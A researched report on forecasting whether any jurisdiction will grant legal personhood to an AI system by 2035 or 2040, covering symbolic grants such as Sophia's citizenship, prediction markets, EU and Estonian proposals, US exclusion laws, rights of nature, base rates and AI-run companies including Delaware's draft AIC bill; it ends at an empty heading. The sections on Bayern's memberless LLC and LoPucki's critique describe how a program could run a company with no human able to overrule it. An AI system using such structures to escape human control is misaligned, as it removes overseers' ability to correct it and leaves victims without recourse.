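# Will any jurisdiction grant legal personhood to an AI system by 2035 or 2040?

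## What would count as granting legal personhood to an AI system

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or bear duties in one's own name. Humans, companies and foundations have it, as do parts of nature in a few countries. Whether a country, state or city will grant it to an artificial intelligence (AI) system by the end of 2035 or 2040 depends heavily on what counts, so a forecaster has to choose a definition before estimating a probability. Saudi Arabia's 2017 declaration that a robot was a citizen meets the loosest definition but falls far short of a strict one.

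### Legal persons and what they can do

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. Every other legal person is a juristic person, and companies are the familiar example. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, adds temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador, and sees little question that a state could put AI systems on the list as well. (Whether a state should do so is another matter, and there Chesterman is sceptical.)

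Theorists were arguing about what makes a company a legal person long before computers existed. Some hold that a company is a real entity with a life apart from its members, and that the law merely acknowledges it. Others hold that a company is a person because a legal system chooses to make it one. Chesterman finds that the second view fits what legislatures and courts do, and that in practice the state decides whether to recognize a legal person. An AI system therefore cannot become a legal person just by growing more intelligent, or by behaving so much like a person that everybody treats it as one. Somebody with the authority to make law has to act, and a forecast can use the date of that act.

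An entity either is a legal person or is not, but the rights and duties that come with the status vary widely. A company can typically sue, be sued, sign contracts, borrow, own property and commit crimes, but it cannot marry. Even in the United States, which arguably protects companies more than any other country does, a company has no right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties. A legislature could instead give AI systems duties but no rights, though Chesterman points out that a machine that cannot own anything could not pay damages if a court ordered it to.

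A legislature could make AI systems legal persons by granting them limited personhood, a short list of rights and duties such as owning assets and answering lawsuits, without giving them everything a human or even a company has. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, makes a similar proposal, under which AIs would get the basic private-law rights that companies already hold. Limited personhood of this kind would not include the right to vote or hold a passport.

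Legal personhood is different from citizenship, which ties a person to a particular state and can bring a vote and a passport. A tourist is a legal person in a country without being its citizen, and a company can do business without being able to vote. Legal personhood is also different from being a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog is a moral patient, yet in most legal systems it is property. Companies are not conscious, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out, but they are legal persons that can own property and pay fines. Evidence that an AI system can suffer might well persuade lawmakers to grant it legal personhood, but the evidence alone would not make it a legal person, and a legislature could grant personhood to a system that feels nothing.

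### Three readings of the question

This leaves three things that "granting legal personhood to an AI" might mean.

In a symbolic grant, a government gives a machine a title, such as citizen or resident, but no enforceable rights or duties.

In an AI-run company, an AI system makes the decisions, but the company is the legal person. The AI picks suppliers and sets prices, while the company owns the money and is the party an unpaid supplier sues. An AI system can gain a lot of practical power this way without gaining any legal status. Recent bills in Delaware and Argentina concern companies of this kind. Announcements that an AI system has been given a formal role can also have no legal effect. In 2014, a Hong Kong venture capital firm made news by appointing a computer program called Vital to its board of directors. Chesterman notes that the appointment had no effect under Hong Kong law,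 and the firm's managing partner later conceded that it merely treated the program as a board member with observer status.

A direct grant is a binding legal act that gives an AI system itself at least one right or duty. For example, a statute that let a certain class of AI systems own a bank balance, and did nothing else, would be a direct grant of very limited personhood.

Of the three, only the direct grant fits the plain meaning of "make an AI system a legal person". The AI-run company should have a separate forecast because it could happen sooner and headline writers are likely to confuse it with a direct grant. The symbolic grant doesn't need a forecast because it has already happened.

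### Sophia, Mirai and Paro

On 25 October 2017, Sophia, a talking humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, appeared on a panel at the Future Investment Initiative in Riyadh. The moderator, the American journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, told the robot, "you have been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), the press release that quotes him, also promoted Neom, a $500 billion business zone that the kingdom had announced the day before. The release mentions no decree, right or duty.

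Apparently no legal instrument followed. The most useful account comes from Thomas Riccio, a theatre professor who wrote characters for the company's robots and became its creative director a few months after the announcement. Riccio (2021) writes in *Sophia Robot* that the news caught the company off guard and that the Saudis never defined the citizenship, which has no legal status and no value beyond publicity. He otherwise defends Sophia warmly, so he isn't trying to belittle the robot. The women who wrote Sophia's lines objected strongly and lobbied the company to return the citizenship, but the company kept it.

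A reporter asked Hanson Robotics what rights Sophia now had, but the company had not answered by the time WGBH (2017) published the story. In the same report, Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, called Sophia's citizenship "more of a public relations exercise" aimed at foreign technology investors. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman, had a four-year-old daughter who lacked Saudi citizenship because her father was Lebanese. Citizenship would have changed the state's obligations to the girl. "It hit a sore spot that a robot has citizenship and my daughter doesn't," Shaikh said.

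Saudi citizenship did not change Sophia's legal position. Riccio puts the robot's fees at $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance, and that money was income for Hanson Robotics. If somebody damaged Sophia, ordinary property law would let the owner sue, not the robot. A visitor injured by Sophia would sue the company or the event's organisers. There is no sign that Sophia owed the Saudi state taxes or anything else. It is also unclear which machine is the citizen. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, four or five Sophias toured the world at the same time, each a slightly different copy of the first. No official ever had to say which of them held the citizenship, because no right or duty depended on the answer.

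Ten days after the Riyadh announcement, Shibuya, a ward of central Tokyo, made a chatbot an official resident. The bot, Shibuya Mirai, has the persona of a seven-year-old boy but no body, and people write to it through the messaging app LINE. The news agency AFP reported in *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017) that the ward issued a special residence certificate and said it wanted to make local government more familiar and hear more opinions from residents. Microsoft, which developed the bot with the ward, wrote in *AI in Japan* (2017) that it helps some 224,000 inhabitants find local services and gives officials a better view of public opinion.

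Mirai did at least receive a document from a public authority, but a residence certificate records where a person lives and does not make its holder a legal person. Neither account of the scheme includes anything about Mirai holding money, making a contract or going to court, and a resident who got wrong information from the bot would have to complain to the ward or to Microsoft.

An older case is Paro, a robot baby seal that care homes use to soothe people with dementia. In 2010 the city of Nanto, in Toyama Prefecture, entered Paro in a family register, with its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as the father. Japanese authorities use these registers to record births, marriages and parentage, and an entry is proof of a human being's nationality. Paro therefore got more formal recognition than Mirai did, but its legal position was the same in substance. Nobody can sue one of the seals or expects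 it to inherit from Shibata, it has no legal duties, and care homes buy it as equipment.

Chesterman dismisses Sophia's citizenship and Mirai's residency as "gimmicks", which seems right. All three cases are symbolic grants, but their details still matter because a loosely written forecasting question could resolve yes on the next such grant.

### How wording has decided forecasts

A forecasting question about AI personhood has arguably already resolved yes without any AI system becoming a person. An early question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probabilities into a community prediction, was *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* It drew 26 forecasters and a community prediction of 25%. It resolved yes, presumably because of the Parliament's resolution of February 2017, which asked the European Commission to consider a status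 of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission did not have to follow the recommendation, as Kirkpatrick (2017) noted that month in *Roman law offers a better guide to robot rights than sci-fi*. The forecasters were right to doubt that the Parliament would make AI systems into persons, but their prediction scored −142.4 on a measure where a constant forecast of 50% earns zero.

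A later question, Metaculus' *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, covers every part of the United States up to the end of 2034. In December 2024, the community prediction from 213 forecasters was 22%, with a range of 12% to 35%. By 12 November 2025 it had fallen to 13%, a figure Metaculus displayed beside will_aldred's question on machine consciousness, *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (2023).

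The "or" in that question means that more than one kind of legal change would be enough for a yes. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told WGBH in 2017 that there could be an argument for restricting violence towards very lifelike robots if such violence desensitised children or adults. A state law of that kind would, on its face, be enough, even though it would protect robots for the sake of people, as a law against cruelty protects dogs without making them persons. A direct grant of any right in the United States would also be enough, so 13% is a rough ceiling on the probability those forecasters gave to such a grant. The question does not cover other countries.

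Manifold, a site where people bet play money, hosts a number of similar markets. The most carefully drafted is *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?*, which stood at 38% in December 2025. To qualify, an AI system must have at least two of three rights: to own assets independently, to maintain financial accounts independently, and to execute transactions in its own name. These rights must come from a federal statute, a ratified treaty, a binding federal regulation or a federal court ruling with nationwide effect, and they must be comparable in scope and enforceability to those of entities such as companies or trusts.

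These criteria rule out symbolic grants and come close to the definition of a direct grant. They also rule out state law, which is a large exclusion because states create most US companies. If Delaware passed a statute that let AI systems own property, this market would stay open. The criteria require that the AI system be "explicitly recognized" as eligible, yet they allow the grant to be explicit or implicit, so someone would have to decide which phrase governs if Congress passed an ambiguous law.

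The 38% deserves little weight. Very few people have traded in the market, and the price was still 38% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property*, which also concerns the United States, stood at 30% in September 2025. Its probability should be the higher of the two, because it runs until 2050, ten years longer, and its title doesn't restrict it to federal law. Commenters there also asked whether a corporation directed by an AI would count, which is the AI-run company reading.

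As of May 2026, the list of related markets beside Manifold's *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person* shows newer prices. The right-hand column shows what each question's wording leaves open.

| Manifold question | Price, May 2026 | What a yes would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI has legal personhood in any country by the end of 2030 | 22% | Which rights or duties came with it |
| Any country's government legally recognises an AI as a "person" deserving of some rights before 2029 | 35% | Whether the AI can enforce any of those rights |
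| Any country grants legal rights to new "nonhuman" entities (AI, robots, aliens) before the end of 2040 | 54% | Whether the new holder is an AI at all |
| AI has legal rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the US before 2035 | 36% | Whether the AI holds a right, or people merely have a duty |
| By the end of 2055, some country treats AIs or robots as non-human persons that hold legal rights | 58% | Whether it happened by 2040 |

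Two comparisons give reason to be cautious about these forecasts. The question on rights or protection from abuse in the United States has the same title on both sites, but the answer was 13% on Metaculus in November 2025 and 36% on Manifold six months later. News could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Of the two markets on recognition by any country, the one with the earlier deadline has the higher price. Traders may think that recognising a "person" deserving of some rights is a much lower bar than granting personhood, or too few of them may have compared the two markets.

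Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty* in the United States before 2050 stands higher than any of these, at 73%, but it covers only protection, so a forecaster who read it as a forecast of personhood would badly overestimate the odds. Manifold's *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally* a person, where the market's estimate is 2050, could lead to the opposite error. It covers both juristic and natural personhood, but a new legal category of AI person would count only if its members had the majority of the rights that other legal persons have. A statute granting limited personhood could therefore make an AI system a legal person without meeting the question's criteria.

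### A checklist for resolving the question

Four checks are enough to sort most announcements.

1. **Who acted?** It should be a legislature, a court or an official with the power to make law on the point. A conference moderator does not qualify, and neither does a parliament that is only advising another body. The resolution criteria should also settle in advance whether a state or a city is enough.
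2. **Does the act bind?** If somebody ignored it, could a court do anything? Sophia's citizenship fails here.
3. **Who holds the right?** If the holder is a company, a trust or a human owner, the event is at most an AI-run company. If the law only forbids people to mistreat the machine, the machine may hold nothing. A direct grant should also identify its holder, which is harder than it sounds: an AI system can be copied and a river cannot, as the Future of Life Institute observes, so the text has to make clear whether the person is a model, one running copy of it or a particular robot.
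4. **Is it in force?** A bill that has passed one chamber is not law, and a statute signed in December 2035 may take effect only in 2036. Court rulings need a rule about appeals. Manifold's market on AI persons counts a ruling even if a higher court later overturns it, while its market on animals waits for the appeals to finish, so the same sequence of judgments could give a yes in one and a no in the other.

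## What legislatures and courts have decided so far

No legislature or court has yet directly granted legal personhood to an AI system. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found only one possible exception, the symbolic citizenship Saudi Arabia gave the robot Sophia. The European Parliament and Estonia's government both considered the idea and dropped it, and four US states have since passed laws against it.

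### "Electronic persons" in the European Union

The best-known proposal for AI personhood appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February 2017. Members were concerned that a self-learning robot might injure somebody when nobody could trace the harm to a mistake by its maker, owner or user. They reasoned that the ordinary rules would then not identify who had to pay. They asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several remedies, including insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", according to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

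If the EU had enacted this, it would have directly granted limited personhood, with a duty to pay damages and, presumably, a right to own the money to pay them. But the Commission never proposed the status. As the law firm Dentons explained at the time, it could refuse as long as it gave reasons.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission against the idea. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that its view of them came partly from science fiction. They also objected to each available legal model. They said that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, and that the status of a company would not fit either, because people direct a company. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor who led the effort, feared that manufacturers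 would use electronic persons to escape their own liability.

The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reached a similar conclusion in November 2019. It found that the law could nearly always attribute harm to an existing person, and that where it could not, giving people new duties would work better than creating a new legal person. An electronic person would also need its own funds, so a victim's compensation would depend on how much money someone had given it.

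The European Parliament reversed its position on 20 October 2020, when it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution stated that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members still thought that an AI system's opacity and autonomy could make it impossible to trace a harmful act to a human decision, but they now proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable for it, much as the law does with car owners. According to the legal news site Lexgo, Parliament also rejected legal personality for AI in a resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day.

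Lawmakers who took the liability problem seriously found a simpler solution than legal personhood, one that leaves a solvent human or company to sue. This makes liability less likely to be the reason for the first grant of personhood. The argument for electronic persons would be stronger if AI systems often caused harm and had no operator that a court could reach.

### Estonia's "kratt law"

Estonia seemed a likelier candidate because it was small, proud of its digital government and keen to attract technology firms. In 2017 its officials began to consider what became known as the kratt law, after a creature in Estonian folklore that a farmer builds from hay and old tools to do farm work. One option was to give AI systems the status of "robot-agent", somewhere between a legal person and property, so that they could act on their owners' behalf.

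The Estonian government's expert group advised against legal personhood for AI in May 2019. The group reasoned that AI systems carried out tasks people set them, so the law could attribute their actions to whichever person, company or public body was using them. That summer the government adopted an AI strategy that included funding for projects and some adjustments to existing law, but no new kind of legal person. Estonia could reopen the question without contradicting the group's reasoning if people came to direct AI systems less closely.

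### Exclusion laws in the United States

Exclusion laws deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance. Alexander and Caviola (2026), a nationality lawyer and a social scientist writing in AI Frontiers, count such bills in 12 states since 2022. Four of the bills have become law.

| State | Date | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Signed 31 March 2022, in force 1 July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
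| North Dakota | Signed April 2023 | In the state's code, "person" does not include AI |
| Utah | Signed 20 March 2024, in force 1 May 2024 | No governmental entity may grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it |
| Tennessee | Became law in April 2026 | In the state's code, "person" does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any machine |

Only two of the four measures that Alexander and Caviola describe as bans prohibit anything. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) rules out personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but preserves the status of companies. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) goes further. It applies to courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself, and it covers the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of human beings, so it rules out even a modest, company-like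 status for an AI system.

The other two laws only define the word "person". North Dakota's bill originally prohibited personhood for AI, animals and corporations, but legislators cut it down to the definition in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*. Tennessee's bill originally defined "life" and "natural person" as well, but a Senate amendment removed those definitions, according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025), and left only the sentence about machines. Judges use such a definition to interpret the state's statutes, but the legislature can still give AI systems a right in a later statute.

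AI was a minor concern in the first of these laws, Idaho's. Its Republican sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it was worried about rights for farm animals. As examples of personhood going too far, she cited an orangutan, a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself, and a planned robot brothel in Texas whose machines, she said, were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found that she had misdescribed the law in all three cases. Nichols also had to replace her first draft, which denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" and so could have denied it to human beings and companies.

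Nichols later explained her reasons more fully to Kalantry, who reports them in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025). She wrote that personhood for AI would undermine natural rights, which come from "the Creator—not algorithms", and would cause confusion in courts and contracts. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, told Kalantry that AI might eventually show human-like features but still would not be a person.

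The Tennessee sponsors were thinking about AI from the start. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists chatbots that ran for office, companies that appointed AI chief executives, and people who killed themselves after becoming attached to a chatbot. Senator Mark Pody wanted to distinguish machines from "God-created life".

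Kalantry objects that these states treat companies as persons, so being human cannot be the test. The objection is sound, but it probably won't persuade the sponsors. Somebody who thinks personhood comes from God will not change their mind because a new model behaves more like a human being. This is a reason to doubt that better AI will weaken the opposition.

Opposition to AI personhood comes from both parties. In Idaho and Utah, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bills and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against, but those bills also covered rivers and animals. Tennessee's bill covered only machines, and it passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). In September 2026 Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, announced a similar bill in Kentucky. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use AI to avoid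 criminal liability, as reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

Ohio's much more detailed House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Its sponsor, the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to the doctrine that God made only human beings in his image, but he also has a practical worry that defendants will blame their software. He told News From The States that courts must say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". A House committee held three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, at which the technology lobby TechNet opposed the bill. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. It will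 lapse unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends.

A state can address Claggett's practical worry without deciding who is a person. Kalantry describes a California law that does this by stopping defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

Exclusion laws have little direct effect on the odds of a grant somewhere, because each binds only its own state and one willing jurisdiction elsewhere is enough. Alexander and Caviola point out that the laws mainly affect judges, who in a common-law system can develop the law themselves and might otherwise have recognised an AI as a person in some unusual case. A legislature can also repeal its exclusion law by an ordinary vote, and Liebman notes that one legal scholar, Linda Halsey, has already urged Idaho to do so. In May 2025 a judge dismissed a lawsuit against Utah's law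 by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, because the case was not fit for a court to decide. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature. They don't want personhood for today's language models, and they accept that an AI system with property rights could accumulate dangerous power. But they object that a blanket ban closes off options lawmakers may want later, such as a narrow status that makes an AI agent answerable for harm, and that a legislature cannot settle whether AI is conscious by declaring that it isn't. They would prefer specific bans, for instance on AI voting or AI marriage. They also rightly warn that laws are politically hard to undo, but a state that wanted AI persons enough to create them would presumably have the votes to repeal a ban.

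### Inventors and authors

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has brought the cases that people most often mistake for rulings on AI personhood. Thaler built a system called DABUS and says it devised a food container and a flashing emergency light by itself. From 2018 he applied for patents in several countries, naming DABUS as the inventor. He claimed the patents for himself, as the owner of DABUS, and never asked for the machine to own them.

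Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him in August 2022, holding that the Patent Act's word for an inventor, "individual", means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in December 2023, but stressed that it was not deciding whether the law ought to protect inventions made by machines. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, though he assumed that a machine could not own a patent, and an appeal court overturned his ruling the next year.

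South Africa granted Thaler a patent in July 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks only whether applicants have filled in the forms properly, so no official had to decide whether a machine can invent anything. Thaler owns the patent, and if a rival copied the food container, he would sue and keep the damages. Being named as the inventor gave DABUS no legal rights or duties.

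Thaler also lost his copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. He had tried to register a picture, naming another of his systems as its author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an author under the Copyright Act must be human, partly because the Act is written for authors who can own property, have heirs and die. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left that ruling in place.

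In all these cases, judges were interpreting the word "inventor" or "author" in a particular statute. They took it as given that the machine was not a legal person, and none held that a legislature could not change that. Thaler's defeats are therefore weaker evidence against a grant of personhood than they look, since a victory would not have directly granted it either.

The animal cases are more informative about how judges might rule. US courts have rejected every attempt to have an animal recognised as a person, including one in 2022 on behalf of Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. Liebman writes that judges have repeatedly said legislatures should decide such a change, and they would probably say the same about an AI system. A few courts abroad have gone further, and one in Argentina declared a cougar a "subject of rights". If a court is the first to grant personhood to an AI, it will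 probably be outside the US.

### Rivers and ecosystems

Legal rights for nature are the best precedent for a new kind of legal person. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed such rights for forests, rivers and the environment as a whole in *Should Trees Have Standing?* The idea was so odd at the time that Stone felt he had to tell readers he was serious. Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas endorsed it in a dissent the same year, but legislatures did not act on it for three decades.

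The Navajo Nation passed a law in 2002 recognising rights of animals and plants. In 2006 Tamaqua, a small town in Pennsylvania, passed the first such municipal ordinance in the United States, which made ecosystems "persons". Ecuador became the first country to give nature rights in its constitution in 2008. In March 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river. The river has two human guardians to speak for it, one chosen by the state and one by the Māori.

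Days later, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking who would pay if flood victims sued a river and how one state's officials could be responsible for rivers that run through several. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling that July, less than four months after it was issued. A forecaster who resolved a question based on the High Court's judgment would have recorded a yes before the stay.

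According to Liebman, six countries, about seven tribal nations and about fifty US municipalities now recognize some form of rights for nature. Few people have tested these laws in court, and in 2020 a federal judge struck down one city's ordinance. Florida barred its local governments from passing more of them.

The Whanganui River precedent carries over to AI in some ways. Nobody had to show that the river was conscious. Lawmakers could design a legal status to fit the holder and appoint people to exercise its rights. Small jurisdictions moved before large ones, so forecasters should watch towns and small states as well as national parliaments.

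But rivers had organized support. Māori had pressed claims over the Whanganui for well over a century, and environmental groups wanted a new tool against pollution. AI systems have no comparable movement behind them so far. A river needs guardians because it cannot act, whereas the usual reason for making an AI system a legal person is that it acts on its own, and having a human guardian approve each decision would defeat much of that purpose. Personhood for AI systems is also easier to abuse, because a company could create many of them and leave them holding its debts, which it could not do with rivers.

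### A base rate for a direct grant

No jurisdiction has directly granted legal personhood to an AI system, so the base rate (how often this has happened in comparable cases) is zero. That doesn't make the probability of a future grant zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the probability of an event that has not happened in any case so far.

The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of a first grant, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without a grant, the probability that the next year also passes without one is (n+1)/(n+2). If it does, the probability for the following year is (n+2)/(n+3). The probability that the next m years all pass without a grant is the product of m such fractions, which simplifies to (n+1)/(n+m+1). The chance of at least one grant in those m years is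 therefore m/(n+m+1).

With 2026 almost over, nine years remain until the end of 2035 and fourteen until the end of 2040. It is harder to choose when to start counting. The count could begin in 1992, when the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum published an early and influential article on legal personhood for AI, or in 2017, when the European Parliament made the idea a matter for lawmakers.

| Counting from | Years without a grant (n) | Grant by end of 2035 | Grant by end of 2040 |
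|---|---|---|---|
| Solum's article, 1992 | 34 | 9/44, about 20% | 14/49, about 29% |
| Parliament's resolution, 2017 | 9 | 9/19, about 47% | 14/24, about 58% |

The gap is large because the rule uses little information besides the start year. At n = 0 it gives a 50% chance of a grant in the first year, and it takes many years without a grant to bring that estimate down to a low level. The chance for the next year is now about 3% counting from 1992, but still 9% counting from 2017. Hardly anyone in early 2017 would have given a 50% chance that some country would create an electronic person within a year, so the higher figures depend heavily on a poor starting assumption.

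The earlier start includes years such as 1995, when no legislature had any reason to consider a grant, so those years are weak evidence of what legislatures will do in the 2030s. The history of nature's rights is also a reason for caution. Tamaqua passed its ordinance 34 years after Stone's article, the same length of time that has now passed since Solum's. A forecaster who applied the rule to town ordinances at the end of 2005 would have estimated a 21% chance of one within nine years, but Tamaqua's passed within nine months.

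On balance, the 1992 figures are the better starting point because the initial guess distorts them less. They still need adjusting, since the rule uses only the number of years. Parliament's reversal and the exclusion laws are reasons for lower figures, while more autonomous AI systems and bills that would let such systems run companies are reasons for higher ones.

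## Companies run by AI as a route to legal personhood

In an AI-run company, an AI system makes the decisions but the company is the legal person. Something close to this already exists. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened as an experiment in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. Legal scholars have debated since 2014 whether such a company could have no human owners. Delaware and Argentina are now considering bills on companies managed by AI.

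### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described the best-known device in 2014. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. The members write an operating agreement, a private contract about how the company will run, and American law leaves them very free in what they put in it. The device works like this:

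1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will carry on if it has no members.
4. The person leaves.

If the company survives the last step, it can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, and no member is left who could overrule the program.

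Whether an LLC without members survives depends on the state. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, which is not on the act's list of provisions that such agreements cannot change. Under Delaware's stricter LLC statute, a company without members dissolves unless somebody joins within 90 days or another period set by the agreement. Bayern also proposed a fallback in which the founder sets up two companies, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both.

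Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, replied that Bayern was reading one rule in isolation. The model act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and much of the rest of the act assumes that members exist. A court would read the statute as a whole and consider what legislators intended, which was surely not to create ownerless companies. The critics would probably win in court, because a judge would most likely be hearing a case about harm the company had caused, and would have strong reason to find that it had dissolved. But no court appears to have ruled on the question, and a company could do a lot of business before one did.

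The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted in 2018 that the device worked, and found that alarming. LoPucki argued that algorithms could control most kinds of company in most countries, that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move if one government tightens its rules. States also compete for registration fees, so none has much reason to tighten its rules first. LoPucki expected criminals to benefit most, because there is nobody to arrest when a program has no human behind it.

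The AI entrepreneur John Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais took a more welcoming view in the journal Science in 2023. According to Stan's summary in *Delaware AIC* (2026), they argued that nothing in several states' current laws clearly stops an AI from running a company. Nay later helped design Delaware's proposal.

Even if Bayern is right, putting an AI program in charge of an LLC does not directly grant the program legal personhood. The LLC is the legal person, and the program has no right to enforce the agreement that puts it in charge. A law like Utah's, which excludes AI from legal personhood, would probably not prevent this arrangement, since nobody has to recognise the program as a person.

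### Laws for companies governed by blockchain software

Several states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The members of a DAO usually vote with digital tokens, and programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) carry out the results automatically. Vermont passed an early law for blockchain-based companies in 2018. Wyoming followed in 2021 with a form of LLC that could describe itself as "algorithmically managed".

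These laws let members tie a company's decisions to software, and they protect members from the company's debts. They do not make the software a person. Wyoming required that somebody be able to update the program, and it dissolves a DAO that takes no action for a year. For a later, nonprofit form of DAO, it requires at least 100 members. Most of the programs also follow fixed rules, such as paying out money after a vote, and do not make business judgments.

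Tennessee and Utah have each passed a DAO law, which lets software help run a company, and an exclusion law, which denies that software can be a person. Their legislators evidently saw no contradiction between the two, so people who oppose AI personhood do not necessarily oppose AI-run companies.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so other states and countries would notice a new kind of company there. The plan began with the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution signed by the governor on 23 July 2025. It directed the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents (a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules). By the end of 2025, the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez,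 had formed a group to work out a structure, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it by 19 November. The draft was written for the 153rd General Assembly, whose term ends at the end of 2026, so a sponsor will almost certainly have to introduce it in the next one. It would then need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber, because it imposes a tax.

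The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, and its only member would provide the money. The chapter on AICs allows this member to be a human or a Delaware business, but the chapter on the sandbox admits only businesses, so no human could be the member directly during the trial.

The draft also blocks both of Bayern's routes. An AIC without a member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other.

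The member has a larger role than the phrase "run by AI" suggests. It owes the company duties of loyalty and care, appoints the AI agent, and can dissolve the company at any time. If the agent is gone, the member must find a replacement within 30 days and run the business itself until then. Stan writes that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under section 81-702 only the member may bring a case to enforce the company's rights.

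The trial would also be narrow. Each test must end within 24 months, and the applicant must swear that it can shut the agent down. The company may test its product only with other businesses and organisations, so a shop like Andon Market could not serve ordinary customers. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

#### Capital, insurance and liability

The Delaware General Assembly draft relies on capital to protect people who deal with an AIC. The member must put in enough cash at the start to make the company "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the company must be able to pay its debts on time, its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The Secretary of State sets the amount, and the draft gives no figure. The draft does not require an AIC to insure the people it might harm,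 and its optional insurance clause concerns claims connected with being a member.

The company is responsible for its own debts. If it had adequate capital when it caused the harm, a victim cannot make the member pay just by arguing that the company was the member's tool. The member is still liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, to stop the company from arguing that software has no intentions.

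Two clauses could conflict. One requires the member to keep the company's capital adequate, a duty creditors can enforce. The other protects the member from the company's debts, even "by way of contribution". If an AIC with $1 million lost a lawsuit for $5 million, it would no longer have adequate capital, and on a literal reading of the first clause the member would have to supply the rest. A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and that would determine how far an AIC limits its member's liability.

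#### The conflict-of-interest criticism

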